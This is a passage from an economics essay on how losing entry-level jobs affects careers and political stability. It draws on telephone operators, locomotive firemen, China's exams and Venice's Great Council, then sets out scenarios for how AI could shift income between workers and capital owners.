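The number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city switched, and it didn't recover. Yet the share of all young women who had a job hardly changed (it rose by 0.03 percentage points). This estimate is less precise than it sounds. Operators' share of all young women fell by 0.66 points, and the margin of error on the employment estimate is about 0.84 points either way, so that result alone can't quite exclude the possibility that none of the would-be operators found other work. The better evidence is that other occupations grew by about as much as telephone operation shrank. The table shows the change in each occupation's share of young working women, in percentage points:

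| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | All, 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 | −1.51 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Office machine operator | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 |

Women in their early twenties often moved into secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often ended up in restaurants, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations that 16- to 20-year-olds worked in fell by about 2%, while for women in their early twenties it barely changed. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay within each occupation also fell, but the census didn't record wages until 1940, and they can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

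A new job also doesn't necessarily lead to a new career. The study measured whether later cohorts had work and what such work typically paid, but not how far they advanced. Office jobs of the period offered little extra pay for experience, so a young woman who became a typist instead of an operator may have matched an operator's starting pay with little prospect of earning more.

Far more people lost a possible first job than there were operator jobs at any one time, because turnover was high. With annual turnover of 40%, a company needs 40 recruits a year to keep 100 operators, or 400 over ten years. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch to dial may have closed off an entry-level job for 10–15% of the cohorts that relied on it most, although operators made up only about 2% of young women's employment in these cities at any one time. The same arithmetic applies to any junior job that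 people hold for only a few years, including many now exposed to AI.

### The operators who already had the job

Women who were already operators did worse than those who came later. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, which was hard because most women changed their surname at marriage. They used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had attached census records from before and after the wedding. This gave them about 27,000 operators, whom they compared with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood.

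Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities, and those who had a job were in occupations that paid around 5% less. Women who had been over 25 at the start had put the most time into the job and had the fewest years left to start again. Compared with women of the same age in other cities, they were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

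Of 78 women displaced as telephone operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, according to a 1933 government survey that Feigenbaum and Gross cite. Many had spent time unemployed, and many earned less than before.

Across the country, though, the remaining operator jobs shifted toward experienced women. Machines took over local calls, while long-distance calls, information and emergencies still needed a person, preferably one with experience. In 1930, about 108,000 of the industry's 182,000 operators were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. By 1940, only about 42,000 of 153,000 were. The number of other operators, most of them older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000.

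This resembles the seniority-biased change that Hosseini and Lichtinger report at firms adopting AI, but the national figures also reflect weaker hiring during the Depression and an increase in married women working. Experience did little to protect operators in a city that had just switched. Total employment of senior workers can therefore rise while many senior workers lose their careers.

### Who trained the typists, and who got in

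Census records don't show who paid to train the additional typists and secretaries. If young women had replaced the telephone company's training with longer schooling at their own expense, school attendance should have risen after a city switched to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear change. But attendance was already rising everywhere in these decades, so many of the new typists probably had more schooling than earlier operators.

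They also found no sign that would-be operators pushed other people out of jobs. If that had happened, young white women should have made up a growing share of secretaries or restaurant workers, but their share didn't grow. Automation took away a good first job that Black women had been unable to get, because AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The study has no data on parents' income, so it can't show whether the remaining jobs went to better-connected applicants.

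Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors, for example, began to hire medical stenographers to take notes. Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Other explanations fit less well. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when a city switched, so cheaper calls can't have caused a boom. Dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The new machines needed technicians, but nearly all of the technicians were men.

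Young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial telephones in cities that suffered the worst contractions early in the Great Depression, where other jobs were scarce. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also had more difficulty absorbing these women.

### Locomotive firemen

Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives, a task that disappeared with the switch to diesel. The job also supplied the next generation of locomotive engineers, or train drivers. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Eng. v. National Mediation Bd* (1968), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that railroads had for many years filled engineer jobs mainly by promoting firemen. The promotion rules dated from 1919, when the federal government was running the railroads. They also protected engineers, who could go back to working as firemen when traffic fell.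 The rules didn't specify any training, and no railroad in the case had an apprentice program, because none needed one. Firemen presumably learned most of an engineer's job by sharing a cab with one.

Railroads at first kept firemen on diesel engines because union agreements generally still required one on every locomotive. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reports management's claim that firemen and other unnecessary employees were costing the industry $600 million a year. After almost four years of failed negotiations, a national strike was close. On August 28, 1963, Congress imposed arbitration for the first time in a peacetime labor dispute. The arbitrators' award of November 26 allowed railroads to eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards. The unions' challenge failed, as *Brotherhood of Railroad Train. v. Chicago, M., St. P. & PR Co* (1964) recounts.

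The arbitrators found no evidence for the common charge that firemen did no useful work, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed when the dispute resumed. They concluded that most freight and yard trains could run safely and efficiently without a fireman. An entry-level job that isn't needed to run a train can still be worth keeping because it prepares workers to become engineers.

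By 1970 the award had eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs, and about 20,000 firemen remained. The Louisville & Nashville had already run short of engineers by April 1966, less than two and a half years after the award, and decided it had to train apprentices from scratch. The Great Northern agreed on terms for a similar program in September 1967. Other railroads expected to need one soon, but some had to wait because the engineers' and firemen's unions each claimed the right to represent the apprentices.

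### Rebuilding the route to engineer

In 1970 the firemen's union wanted many of the lost jobs back. It argued that firemen made trains safer and more efficient, reduced the strain on engineers, and provided a pool of trained people to promote. It also presented figures on a shortage of engineers, which it attributed to the cuts. The railroads replied that restoring all 18,000 jobs would cost $233 million a year, or about $13,000 per job. Together with the cost of the existing firemen, that would have taken about two thirds of the industry's 1969 net operating income.

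Emergency Board No. 177 refused to restore the firemen's jobs but recommended that railroads develop a program, with the union's help, to give workers the training those jobs had once provided. It also wanted the railroads to stop hiring firemen, protect those already employed, and combine the job with that of the brakeman, another member of the train crew.

The United Transportation Union and the railroads eventually agreed to keep the fireman's job but make it a short period of preparation for the engineer's. They signed the agreement on July 19, 1972, and amended it in 1978, and the union's *National Training Agreement* (1997) reprints the text. New recruits had to join as firemen and complete a training program before they could become engineers. They had to enter the program within a year of being hired, and it could last no more than six months, so a beginner could qualify in about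 18 months. Older rules requiring longer minimum service no longer applied unless a railroad and the union chose to keep them.

The railroads paid for the training. They provided the classrooms and books, covered travel and lodging for trainees who had to study away from home, and paid a weekly wage that by December 1995 was at least $653.56. In return, trainees had to pass the final exam within two attempts or lose their jobs.

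The agreement also made it easier for senior workers to teach. A trainee could drive the train under an engineer's direction, and the engineer would not be held responsible for rough handling or a broken coupling. Trainees who needed the experience could temporarily take over another fireman's regular run, and if that fireman was more senior, the railroad had to make up any lost pay. The surgeons whom Beane studied had no such arrangement to offset the delay when a resident operated slowly. However, the protection for engineers applied only on the minority of railroads where the United Transportation Union also represented them.

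Twenty-five years later the union was still administering the agreement, so the new route lasted. It isn't clear whether it produced engineers as good as those from the old route. The union told the 1970 board that accidents had increased as firemen disappeared, but the railroads disputed the connection. That argument was about having a second person in the cab, not about how engineers had learned to drive. A fair test would compare the safety records of engineers from the old and new routes who had similar trains and years of experience.

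### How many juniors a ladder needs

The railroad figures also suggest that a profession can rebuild its ladder and still employ far fewer juniors. In 1970 the engineers' union had 35,700 members. If 5% of them left each year, which is only a guess, railroads would need about 1,800 new engineers annually. Before the award they had roughly 38,000 firemen, enough to fill those vacancies for 21 years. Under the 1972 agreement, with each recruit taking 18 months to qualify, the number of trainees needed at any one time would be:

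1,800 new engineers a year × 1.5 years = 2,700 trainees

The old system therefore probably had many more firemen than it needed for training alone. But each district promoted from its own seniority list, so surplus firemen in one district couldn't fill vacancies in another. This may explain how a railroad could run short of engineers while the industry still had thousands of firemen.

A training program like this one can maintain the supply of senior workers without restoring the lost junior jobs. It also doesn't determine who gets the remaining places. The 1972 agreement banned discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin or sex, and firemen entered the program in order of seniority, so a manager couldn't move a favorite to the front. But the seniority list only covered people who had already been hired. The agreement gives no figures on recruits, and a railroad could have hired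 mostly the sons of its engineers and still followed the seniority rule.

Senior workers got a small share of the savings. Railroads estimated that they saved more than $1 billion in the six years after the award. BLET's *Standard Daily and Mileage Rates of Pay as of July 1, 2020*, a pay schedule for members of the engineers' union, still includes an extra $6 per basic day for working without a fireman where a 1950 agreement would have required one. That is about 2% of a daily rate of around $250.

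### Why the railroads paid

Becker's theory makes it surprising that railroads paid for training, since an engineer can drive a train for any railroad. One likely reason is seniority, because an engineer who moved to another railroad normally had to start near the bottom of its seniority list, with the worst runs and the highest risk of demotion. Railroads could therefore expect to keep most of the people they trained. They also had few places to find replacements, because their competitors had cut the same job at the same time.

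Law and software firms have less protection, because their staff can change employers without losing rank. Training a lawyer also takes far longer. A railroad could correct a shortage about 18 months after noticing it, while a law firm that resumed training in 2036 might have to wait until 2046 for new partners. A single national agreement covered most of the railroad industry, so a company that trained engineers knew its competitors had to do the same, but law and software firms have no comparable agreement.

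Telephone companies had less reason to rebuild a path for beginners. They still needed experienced operators for the harder calls, but in 1940 they had plenty, because so many women had learned the work before the machines arrived. A profession that stops hiring beginners can rely on its experienced workers for years, so the lack of an immediate shortage is little evidence of what will happen when they retire. Those retirements mattered much less for operators because the machines eventually took over the rest of the local network as well.

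Both cases are easy to find because the job disappeared visibly and somebody kept good records. Choosing cases this way can mislead, because an occupation that lost its entry-level job and slowly declined may have left no arbitration award or census code to study. Two cases are also too few to establish how often ladders recover.

In these cases, one occupation also lost its entry-level jobs while others kept hiring. The young women who became secretaries depended on that hiring, and the Depression cities show what could happen without it. AI, by contrast, can affect law, accounting, programming and customer support in the same few years. Young people's employment in occupations less exposed to AI has kept growing so far, but those occupations may not stay safe for as long as secretarial work did.

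| Question | Telephone operators | Locomotive firemen |
|---|---|---|
| What removed the first rung? | Dial telephones and mechanical switching, city by city from the late 1910s | Diesel engines made firemen less necessary, and the 1963 award let railroads cut most freight and yard jobs |
| What replaced it? | Secretarial jobs for many women in their early twenties, and more often restaurant work for teenagers | Apprentice programs from 1966, then a national route from fireman to engineer in 1972 |
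| Who then paid for training? | Unknown for the new jobs, with no clear rise in school attendance after the switch | The railroads, including trainees' wages |
| Who got in? | Older women held more of the remaining operator jobs, and AT&T still excluded Black women in 1940 | New recruits in order of seniority, under a ban on discrimination, but their family backgrounds are unknown |
| What happened to existing workers? | Many lost the job, and some left work altogether or moved to lower-paying occupations | 18,000 firemen's jobs went by 1970, and those who remained got priority for training as engineers |

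## Historical studies of closed paths to the elite and political conflict

The career paths that firemen and telephone operators lost led to better jobs but not to political power. When a society closes a route into its ruling elite, the people who had hoped to take it may turn against the government. China closed such a route in 1905, and the dynasty fell six years later. But in Venice, rich families closed one between 1297 and 1323, and their descendants were still in control centuries later.

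### China abolishes its examinations

China had held civil service examinations for 1,300 years, and under its last two dynasties they were the main way into the elite. Candidates wrote essays on Confucian texts, first in their home prefecture (a group of counties), then in the provincial capital and finally in the national capital. Passing the first exam was enough to join the gentry. Those who passed were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and could earn a living by teaching, assisting officials or managing local affairs.

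About two million men competed for some 30,000 places each time the first exam was held. If all had been equally good, a man who tried ten times would have had about a 14% chance of ever passing. But men could try at any age and as often as they liked. Only 30–40% of households owned enough land to support a candidate, though clans often paid for promising boys from poorer families. Historians estimate that 40–60% of successful candidates had neither a father nor a grandfather who had held a degree.

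Reformers blamed the exams for China's lack of engineers and scientists, and in January 1904 the court agreed to phase them out over ten years. After Japan, which had modern schools, defeated Russia in a war, the court abruptly abolished all three levels of the exams on September 2, 1905. The government began to favor men with foreign degrees. Many gentry families could send their sons to study abroad, but few others could.

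Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, used the quotas for China's civil service exams to measure how much hope of joining the elite people in each place lost when the exams ended. The government limited how many men could pass in each prefecture. It usually gave a county 8, 12, 15 or 20 places and didn't adjust the number as the population changed. If two counties had 15 places each, but one had 100,000 people and the other 300,000, a boy in the smaller county had three times the chance of passing, so he lost more when the exams ended.

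Bai and Jia compared 262 Chinese prefectures between 1900 and 1906, using difference-in-differences and lists of 1,277 members of revolutionary groups. After China abolished its civil service exam in 1905, doubling a prefecture's exam quota per person was associated with a rise of about 7.7 percentage points in the chance that at least one person from there joined a revolutionary group in a given year, compared with an average chance of 16%. Prefectures with twice the quota were also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in the 1911 revolution, compared with an average of about 16%.

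High-quota prefectures had not produced more revolutionaries than others before the exams were abolished in September 1905. They were also no more likely to have taken part in the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners that had little to do with the exams, so they probably weren't more rebellious in general. The largest revolutionary group was founded only a month before the abolition, which makes the effects of the two events harder to separate. But among people who joined that group in 1905, quotas predicted where members came from only for those who joined after the abolition.

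A simple model explains why generous quotas could make such a difference:

benefit of joining = share of others who join × ease of organizing × (chance of rising after a revolution − chance of rising without one) × (elite income − ordinary income)

Suppose a revolution would give a man a 6% chance of entering the elite. Where quotas are generous, the exams give him a 5% chance, so a revolution would add one percentage point. Where quotas are tight, the exams give him a 1% chance, so a revolution would add five points. If abolishing the exams cuts his chance without a revolution to 0.5% in both places, the benefit of a revolution grows by 4.5 points where quotas were generous and by half a point where they were tight. The formula also implies a weaker effect where people find it hard to organize, and Bai and Jia found this in prefectures where people spoke several dialects.

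Other explanations fit less well. Tax revenue didn't fall more in high-quota provinces, as it would have if the government had lost control there. Students who had been to Japan were more likely to become revolutionaries, but this was equally true before 1905. The number of men who had already passed the highest exam made no difference either. In the published version, Bai and Jia (2016) therefore attribute the result to "would-be elites". Losing the first step of the career ladder mattered more than losing the later ones.

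But very few of these men became revolutionaries. The 1,277 recorded members equal less than 0.1% of the two million who sat each exam, though a revolution may need only a few organizers. Comparing prefectures also can't show whether the dynasty would have survived if it had kept the exams, since it had already lost several wars. Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary leader, thought abolition was decisive, asking "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?"

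### Venice closes its Great Council

Long-distance trade made medieval Venice rich and gave some poor Venetians a way to move up in society. Many of them started as traveling merchants under a contract called the commenda, known in Venice as the colleganza. An investor who stayed at home supplied the money, and the merchant did the work. They normally split any profit 75% to the investor and 25% to the merchant, and the investor bore any loss.

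*International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) reproduces a contract from 1199 under which Zaccaria Stagnario took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople. If he doubled the money, he would earn 75 pounds without having invested any of his own. For someone without capital, the contract worked much like an entry-level job. Stagnario's grandfather had been a slave, but by 1207 Stagnario was an adviser to the governor of the Venetians in Constantinople and was financing other men's voyages.

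Merchants in Venice used their new wealth to limit the power of the doge, the city's ruler. After 1032, doges could no longer choose their own successors, and in 1172 the leading merchants set up a parliament, the Great Council, in which successful newcomers could win seats. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, when 50 new families held 13% of the seats.

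Some of the great families were losing influence, and in 1297, after four failed attempts, they got the council to change its membership rules. Recent members now kept their seats almost automatically, while outsiders found it increasingly hard to get in. From 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join.

The council then restricted trade. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their own officially assessed wealth, which a poor merchant with a commenda needed to do. Only nobles, meaning members of council families, could bid to run the state's galleys, which carried the most valuable cargo. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving contracts from 1241–1261 and 27% of those from 1310–1323, but only one of the 34 from 1324–1342. Different notaries served different customers, which could distort this comparison, but the share also fell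 within a single notary's records, from 16% to 3%. Commoners could still trade on less profitable routes.

Puga and Trefler use a model to explain why the council closed politics first and trade later. It has a simple condition for avoiding a successful revolt:

strength of each member × number of members ≥ number of people harmed

A hypothetical city has 100 council members, 350 people of middling wealth who might hope to join them, and 550 poor people. Each member counts as four people in a fight, because the council controls the state's forces. Making seats hereditary would harm only the middle group, so the council would win by 400 to 350. Banning outsiders from trade would harm all 900 people outside the council, and the council would lose. But if it first admitted 100 of the richest outsiders, its 200 members would have a strength of 800, just enough against the 800 people still outside.

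Venice's Great Council grew from about 415 members to about 950 while it was closing. Of the 257 families in it by 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Admission didn't make these families powerful. None of those without seats in the records from 1261 to 1296 became important in the marriage alliances that nobles later used to finance the galleys. By 1495–1529, 12 families held half of the galley trade. Many nobles were poor, but they kept their votes and could get government jobs that commoners couldn't.

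The closure nearly failed anyway. In 1300 an overheard conversation exposed a plot to attack the council, and in 1310 a defector and a violent storm helped defeat an armed uprising. Within a month the council created the Council of Ten, a secretive body that hunted down the rebels and later ran its own police force. Historians disagree about whether the rebels were fighting the closure or pursuing personal and family feuds.

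Venice is good evidence that step 5 of the argument can happen, since rich families there used political power to keep newcomers out. But in Venice the political closure came first and destroyed the entry-level route, whereas the concern about AI is that technology destroys the route and political closure follows.

### Graduates without suitable jobs

A society can also disappoint would-be elites by educating more people than it has good jobs for, even if it closes no paths to the elite. In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, Campante and Chor (2012) argue that this helped cause the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. Eight of the 20 countries where average schooling had risen most since 1980 were members of the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Many of these countries also had high unemployment.

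Unemployment can lead to protest by making people angry, but Campante and Chor emphasize that people with poor job prospects also give up less by protesting. A graduate without a good job, for example, gives up less by spending a week on protests than one with a good job. This effect is particularly strong for educated people because the skills they learned at school are useful both at work and in politics, which could explain why they respond so strongly even if they are no angrier than everyone else.

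Survey data from 40 countries fit this account. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to join lawful demonstrations in countries where schooling had risen a lot, but only if unemployment was also high. The pattern was less clear for voting, which takes little time. In related work, Campante and Chor found that education was more strongly linked to protest among people who earned less than their qualifications would predict.

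Campante and Chor present these findings only as correlations. Across countries between 1990 and 2009, a rise of about six percentage points in unemployment was associated with a 36% higher chance that the country's leader would change. Unemployment alone accounted for about 70% of that increase, and its combination with rising education accounted for the other 30%. Educated people also earned unusually little for their qualifications in Morocco and Jordan, yet both countries had milder protests than Egypt. Other analysts put more weight on how opposition groups, armies and security services reacted to one another once the protests had begun.

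Democracies seem to handle the same pressure differently because voters can remove a government without a revolution. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries combined large gains in schooling with high unemployment. Most were democracies, and 13 of the 19 changed their leader at least once between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight such countries in the Middle East did, and one was Iraq, where a foreign occupation was ending.

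Campante and Chor's *'The People Want the Fall of the Regime'* also links this kind of unrest to stronger pressure for democracy. That pressure may not produce democracy, however. An essay from the Economic Research Forum describes how the hopes of the Arab uprisings gave way to counter-revolution, civil war and failed states.

### Elite overproduction

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed a more general theory from revolutions in early modern Europe, and Peter Turchin extended it to the present. Its best-known idea is elite overproduction, in which the number of people who want elite positions grows faster than the number of positions. Those who miss out may then lead discontented ordinary people against the government. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe the formula behind it:

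political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Low wages relative to GDP per person, a large urban population and many people in their twenties all raise popular discontent. Government debt and public distrust measure the weakness of the state. The middle term is:

competition within the elite = (elite share of the population ÷ government jobs per person) × (GDP per person ÷ average elite income)

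If the elite doubles in size while the number of government jobs and the total income available to the elite stay the same, twice as many people compete for each job and average elite income halves, so competition rises fourfold. Because the three main terms are multiplied together, stress also rises fourfold if the other two stay the same.

In 2010 Turchin predicted that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, although riots and anti-government demonstrations had been declining for decades. He was right about the direction, as riots and demonstrations both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and the pattern in Britain was similar.

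Turchin's correct forecast of unrest is much weaker evidence for elite overproduction in particular. His model estimates the size of the elite from wages instead of counting its members, on the assumption that more people move into the elite when workers get a smaller share of output. In the model, the same fall in relative wages therefore raises both popular discontent and elite competition, so a correct forecast can't show that frustrated elites contributed to the unrest. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause such as the financial crisis.

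The forecast was vague about how much instability would confirm it, and Turchin is one of the two people who judged it a success. Most of the American events after 2010 were peaceful demonstrations, which are a normal part of democracy. A better test would count law graduates, doctoral students or failed candidates for office directly and check whether those people led the unrest.

### Why people wait

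Most people who miss out don't revolt, and the economist Albert Hirschman offered one reason in 1973. He imagined a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel, with both lanes going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver is pleased at first, because it suggests the jam is clearing. But if the driver's own lane stays still, the driver becomes angry and may try to cross into the moving one. Hirschman called this the tunnel effect. People can tolerate growing inequality for years while they expect their own turn, then lose patience even if inequality rises no further.

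The same expectation can affect whether people support redistribution. Suppose three people earn $20,000, $30,000 and $100,000, and equal sharing would give each of them $50,000. The person earning $30,000 would gain from sharing this year. But if that person has a 40% chance of earning $100,000 in future and will otherwise stay at $30,000, their expected income is $58,000, so they would expect to lose from a permanent policy of equal sharing. If the chance is only 10%, their expected income is $37,000 and they would expect to gain. Someone who dislikes risk might favor sharing in both cases.

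Bénabou and Ok formalized this idea in 2001 as the "prospect of upward mobility" hypothesis. Bai and Jia, who see the Chinese exams as an example, cite supporting evidence from the United States, Russia and some other OECD countries. That evidence concerns opinions about redistribution, and people who dislike redistribution may also be more likely to believe that anyone can succeed. The Chinese case is useful because the government changed people's prospects suddenly, and researchers can observe what people did instead of relying on survey answers.

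The exams could have kept people patient even though most candidates failed, because candidates could always try again. A profession that hires 60 beginners instead of 100 may likewise keep most applicants hopeful, especially if they think hiring will recover. Hirschman expected people to lose patience sooner if they saw those getting ahead as a separate group whose success was no guide to their own chances. If the remaining junior jobs visibly went to the children of partners, rejected applicants would have less reason to wait.

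### Why the dynasty fell and the oligarchs survived

One difference between Venice and China was the government's control of force. The Venetian council survived two revolts partly by luck, then built a police force before a third could succeed. The Chinese government also put down most of the early uprisings, but its own soldiers started the one that succeeded, at Wuchang in October 1911. Bargaining theories of democracy start from this threat of revolt, which matters less to rulers who can rely on their troops.

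The two governments also treated their most dangerous opponents differently. Venice admitted many of the rich newcomers who could have led a revolt. China's government offered other careers to some men who had already passed the higher exams, but did little for the much larger number who still hoped to pass the first. Those still hoping to pass were young, like the revolutionaries. The median age in the largest revolutionary group was 24, about the average age at which men had passed the first exam.

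Excluded Venetians also had better alternatives than Chinese exam candidates. They could trade in cheaper goods or go into manufacturing, which eventually overtook shipping in the city's economy. The candidates had spent years memorizing Confucian texts, knowledge that was worth much less outside the exams, and China had few modern schools where they could start again.

On these points, a graduate who can't find a junior job because of AI is better off than a failed Chinese candidate. Other occupations are still hiring, and in a democracy the graduate can vote. The junior jobs also disappear through thousands of separate hiring decisions rather than a decree that graduates could protest against. Revolt therefore seems less likely than it was in China, unless many occupations close at once and people stop expecting them to reopen.

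Venice looks like the more relevant warning for a rich democracy, though it is only one case. Established firms could act much as its council did, hiring the most capable outsiders or buying their companies while lobbying for rules that keep the rest out. Those left out would then have fewer people with the money and skill to organize them.

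## Theories of who gains economic and political power

Venice's great families were already rich when they closed the council, so the winners were known in advance. With AI they depend on how far the technology climbs from junior work into senior work. There are three main possibilities:

- Scenario A: AI does junior tasks but not senior ones. Established seniors become scarce and earn more until they retire.
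- Scenario B: AI does senior work too. Income moves from workers at every level to the owners of capital.
- Scenario C: AI spreads expertise, so people with little training can do expert work. Seniors and well-qualified juniors both lose the extra pay that their skills used to bring.

A profession can pass through more than one of these, and law could be in one while programming is in another.

### Scenario A: AI stops at junior tasks

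Suppose clients spend $16 million a year on a profession's senior work, regardless of the price. With 80 seniors, each earns $200,000. If the number falls to 64, each earns $250,000, but the group still earns $16 million. The group earns more only if clients need the work so badly that they spend more in total as it gets scarcer. If AI lets each senior do 25% more, 64 seniors can do as much as 80 did before, and clients have no reason to pay more for the same work.

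Senior workers become scarce slowly. In the earlier example where employers halved the number of juniors, the number of seniors took ten years to fall by about a third. A 60-year-old partner would retire before most of the gain arrived. People who are about 35 and have just qualified would gain the most, because they could sell a scarce skill for 30 years. Their advantage would shrink once employers responded to high senior pay by training beginners again and those beginners qualified.

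Senior workers might try to delay that through licensing. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that about 29% of American workers needed a government license and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages. Some of that difference may reflect the ability of the people who get licenses. Still, a profession could raise its experience requirements just as the jobs that provide the experience disappear.

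This would be a milder concentration of power than the full argument predicts, since the United States has more than a million lawyers. If it were happening, senior pay would grow faster than both junior pay and profits in professions that had cut junior hiring. The ADP payroll records show little change in base pay at any age, but the widening pay gap in accounting job advertisements is consistent with that prediction.

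### Scenario B: AI does senior work too

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. But more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, which raises them. In a simplified version of the model, a is the share of tasks that machines can do, and each worker has K machines:

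output per worker = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ K + (1 − a)²)

This version assumes that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. It also assumes that one machine does as much as one worker on any task the machine can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
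| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 50% |
| 100% | 16 | 17.0 | 1.00 | 6% |

When the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 50% to 80% and the number of machines stays the same, output grows but wages fall by more than half. If the number of machines then quadruples, wages rise well above their old level. But wages collapse when machines can also do the last 20% of tasks, because a worker is then worth no more than one extra machine. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence about wages after full automation.

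Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work. Growth then depends on adding computing power. Some people may still work in jobs that aren't essential to growth, but they can't earn more than it would cost to have AI do the same work. If AI can do a lawyer's work for $30 an hour, a client who doesn't care who does it won't pay the lawyer $40.

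The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, then falls toward zero even if wages don't. Suppose it would take 10 units of computing power to replace all human workers, and the economy has 90 units. People contribute 10% of the total. Once the economy has 990 units, they contribute 1% and earn the same wages.

If AI can do the work that trained people do now, the loss of entry-level training would do little damage to output. A country with no young lawyers could still have excellent legal work. But its people would have less bargaining power, because they couldn't do the work themselves if the AI's owners raised the price or refused to serve them.

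### Capital in the 22nd century

If wages matter less, the distribution of income depends more on who owns capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth naturally concentrates because the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so as owners accumulated machines, wages rose and each additional machine earned less. They expect Piketty to be right once AI and robots replace workers entirely, because this limit on returns will disappear.

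Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families both earn a 10% return and have no wages. The richer one saves 80% of its income, so its wealth grows by 8% a year. The poorer one saves 20%, so its wealth grows by 2%. After 30 years, the ratio of their wealth is more than five times what it was at the start. Rich families can also make private investments that ordinary savers can't. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would prevent extreme inequality.

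The economic objection is that full automation is a very demanding assumption. In the third row of the table, machines do 80% of tasks and workers still get half the output. Capital and labor are also complements overall in most estimates from past data. But those estimates are based on older machines, so we can't use them to predict the effects of AI once it can do everything.

Ben Thompson raised another objection in the newsletter Stratechery in January 2026, arguing that if people want work done by humans, that preference will create jobs. This demand sets a minimum for labor's share of income. If owners of capital spend 15% of their income on live music, personal care and other services from humans, workers receive about that share of it, however much other work machines can do. However, performers and carers who depend on rich customers may not have much political influence.

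Trammell and Patel assume in *Dos Capital* (2026) that humans keep control of AI systems that do all the work, and that property rights survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, questions these assumptions. If either fails, owning shares in 2026 won't guarantee anyone an income in 2100. His objection makes predictions about the returns on today's fortunes much less reliable, but it doesn't imply a more equal future.

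The signs of Scenario B would be rising profits and falling demand for both senior and junior workers. Capital can keep earning income after its owners retire, so how long their gains last depends mainly on politics.

### Scenario C: AI spreads expertise

Automation can also make expertise less valuable without making people unnecessary. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson studied four decades of changes in American occupations. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the simpler tasks, because fewer people were qualified for the remaining work. When automation removed the expert tasks instead, more people could do the job, so employment rose and pay fell.

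The same technology can automate the routine part of one job and the expert part of another. Computers took over routine calculations from accounting clerks, who were left with harder problems. Computers also took over record-keeping and pricing, which had been the expert part of inventory clerks' jobs.

Scenario C would most benefit clients, who would pay lower prices, and people who could never have afforded lengthy training. A paralegal, for example, might handle a divorce that used to need a lawyer. Career ladders would get shorter, so losing the first rung would do less harm. The companies that supply the AI could take much of the gain by charging high fees, unless competition kept their prices down.

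The customer support agents described earlier are the best example of Scenario C so far, since AI helped the weakest agents most and the strongest hardly at all. If this pattern were general, employers would be dropping experience requirements and the pay gap between seniors and juniors would be shrinking. Instead, junior hiring has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. Scenario C could also be brief, because an AI that can guide a beginner through expert work may soon be able to do that work alone.

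### How far AI has climbed

AI's abilities now reach well into senior work, but unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on mostly software-related tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

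In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for somebody with little knowledge of the project, such as a new hire. An experienced insider might finish it much sooner. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve collaboration, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

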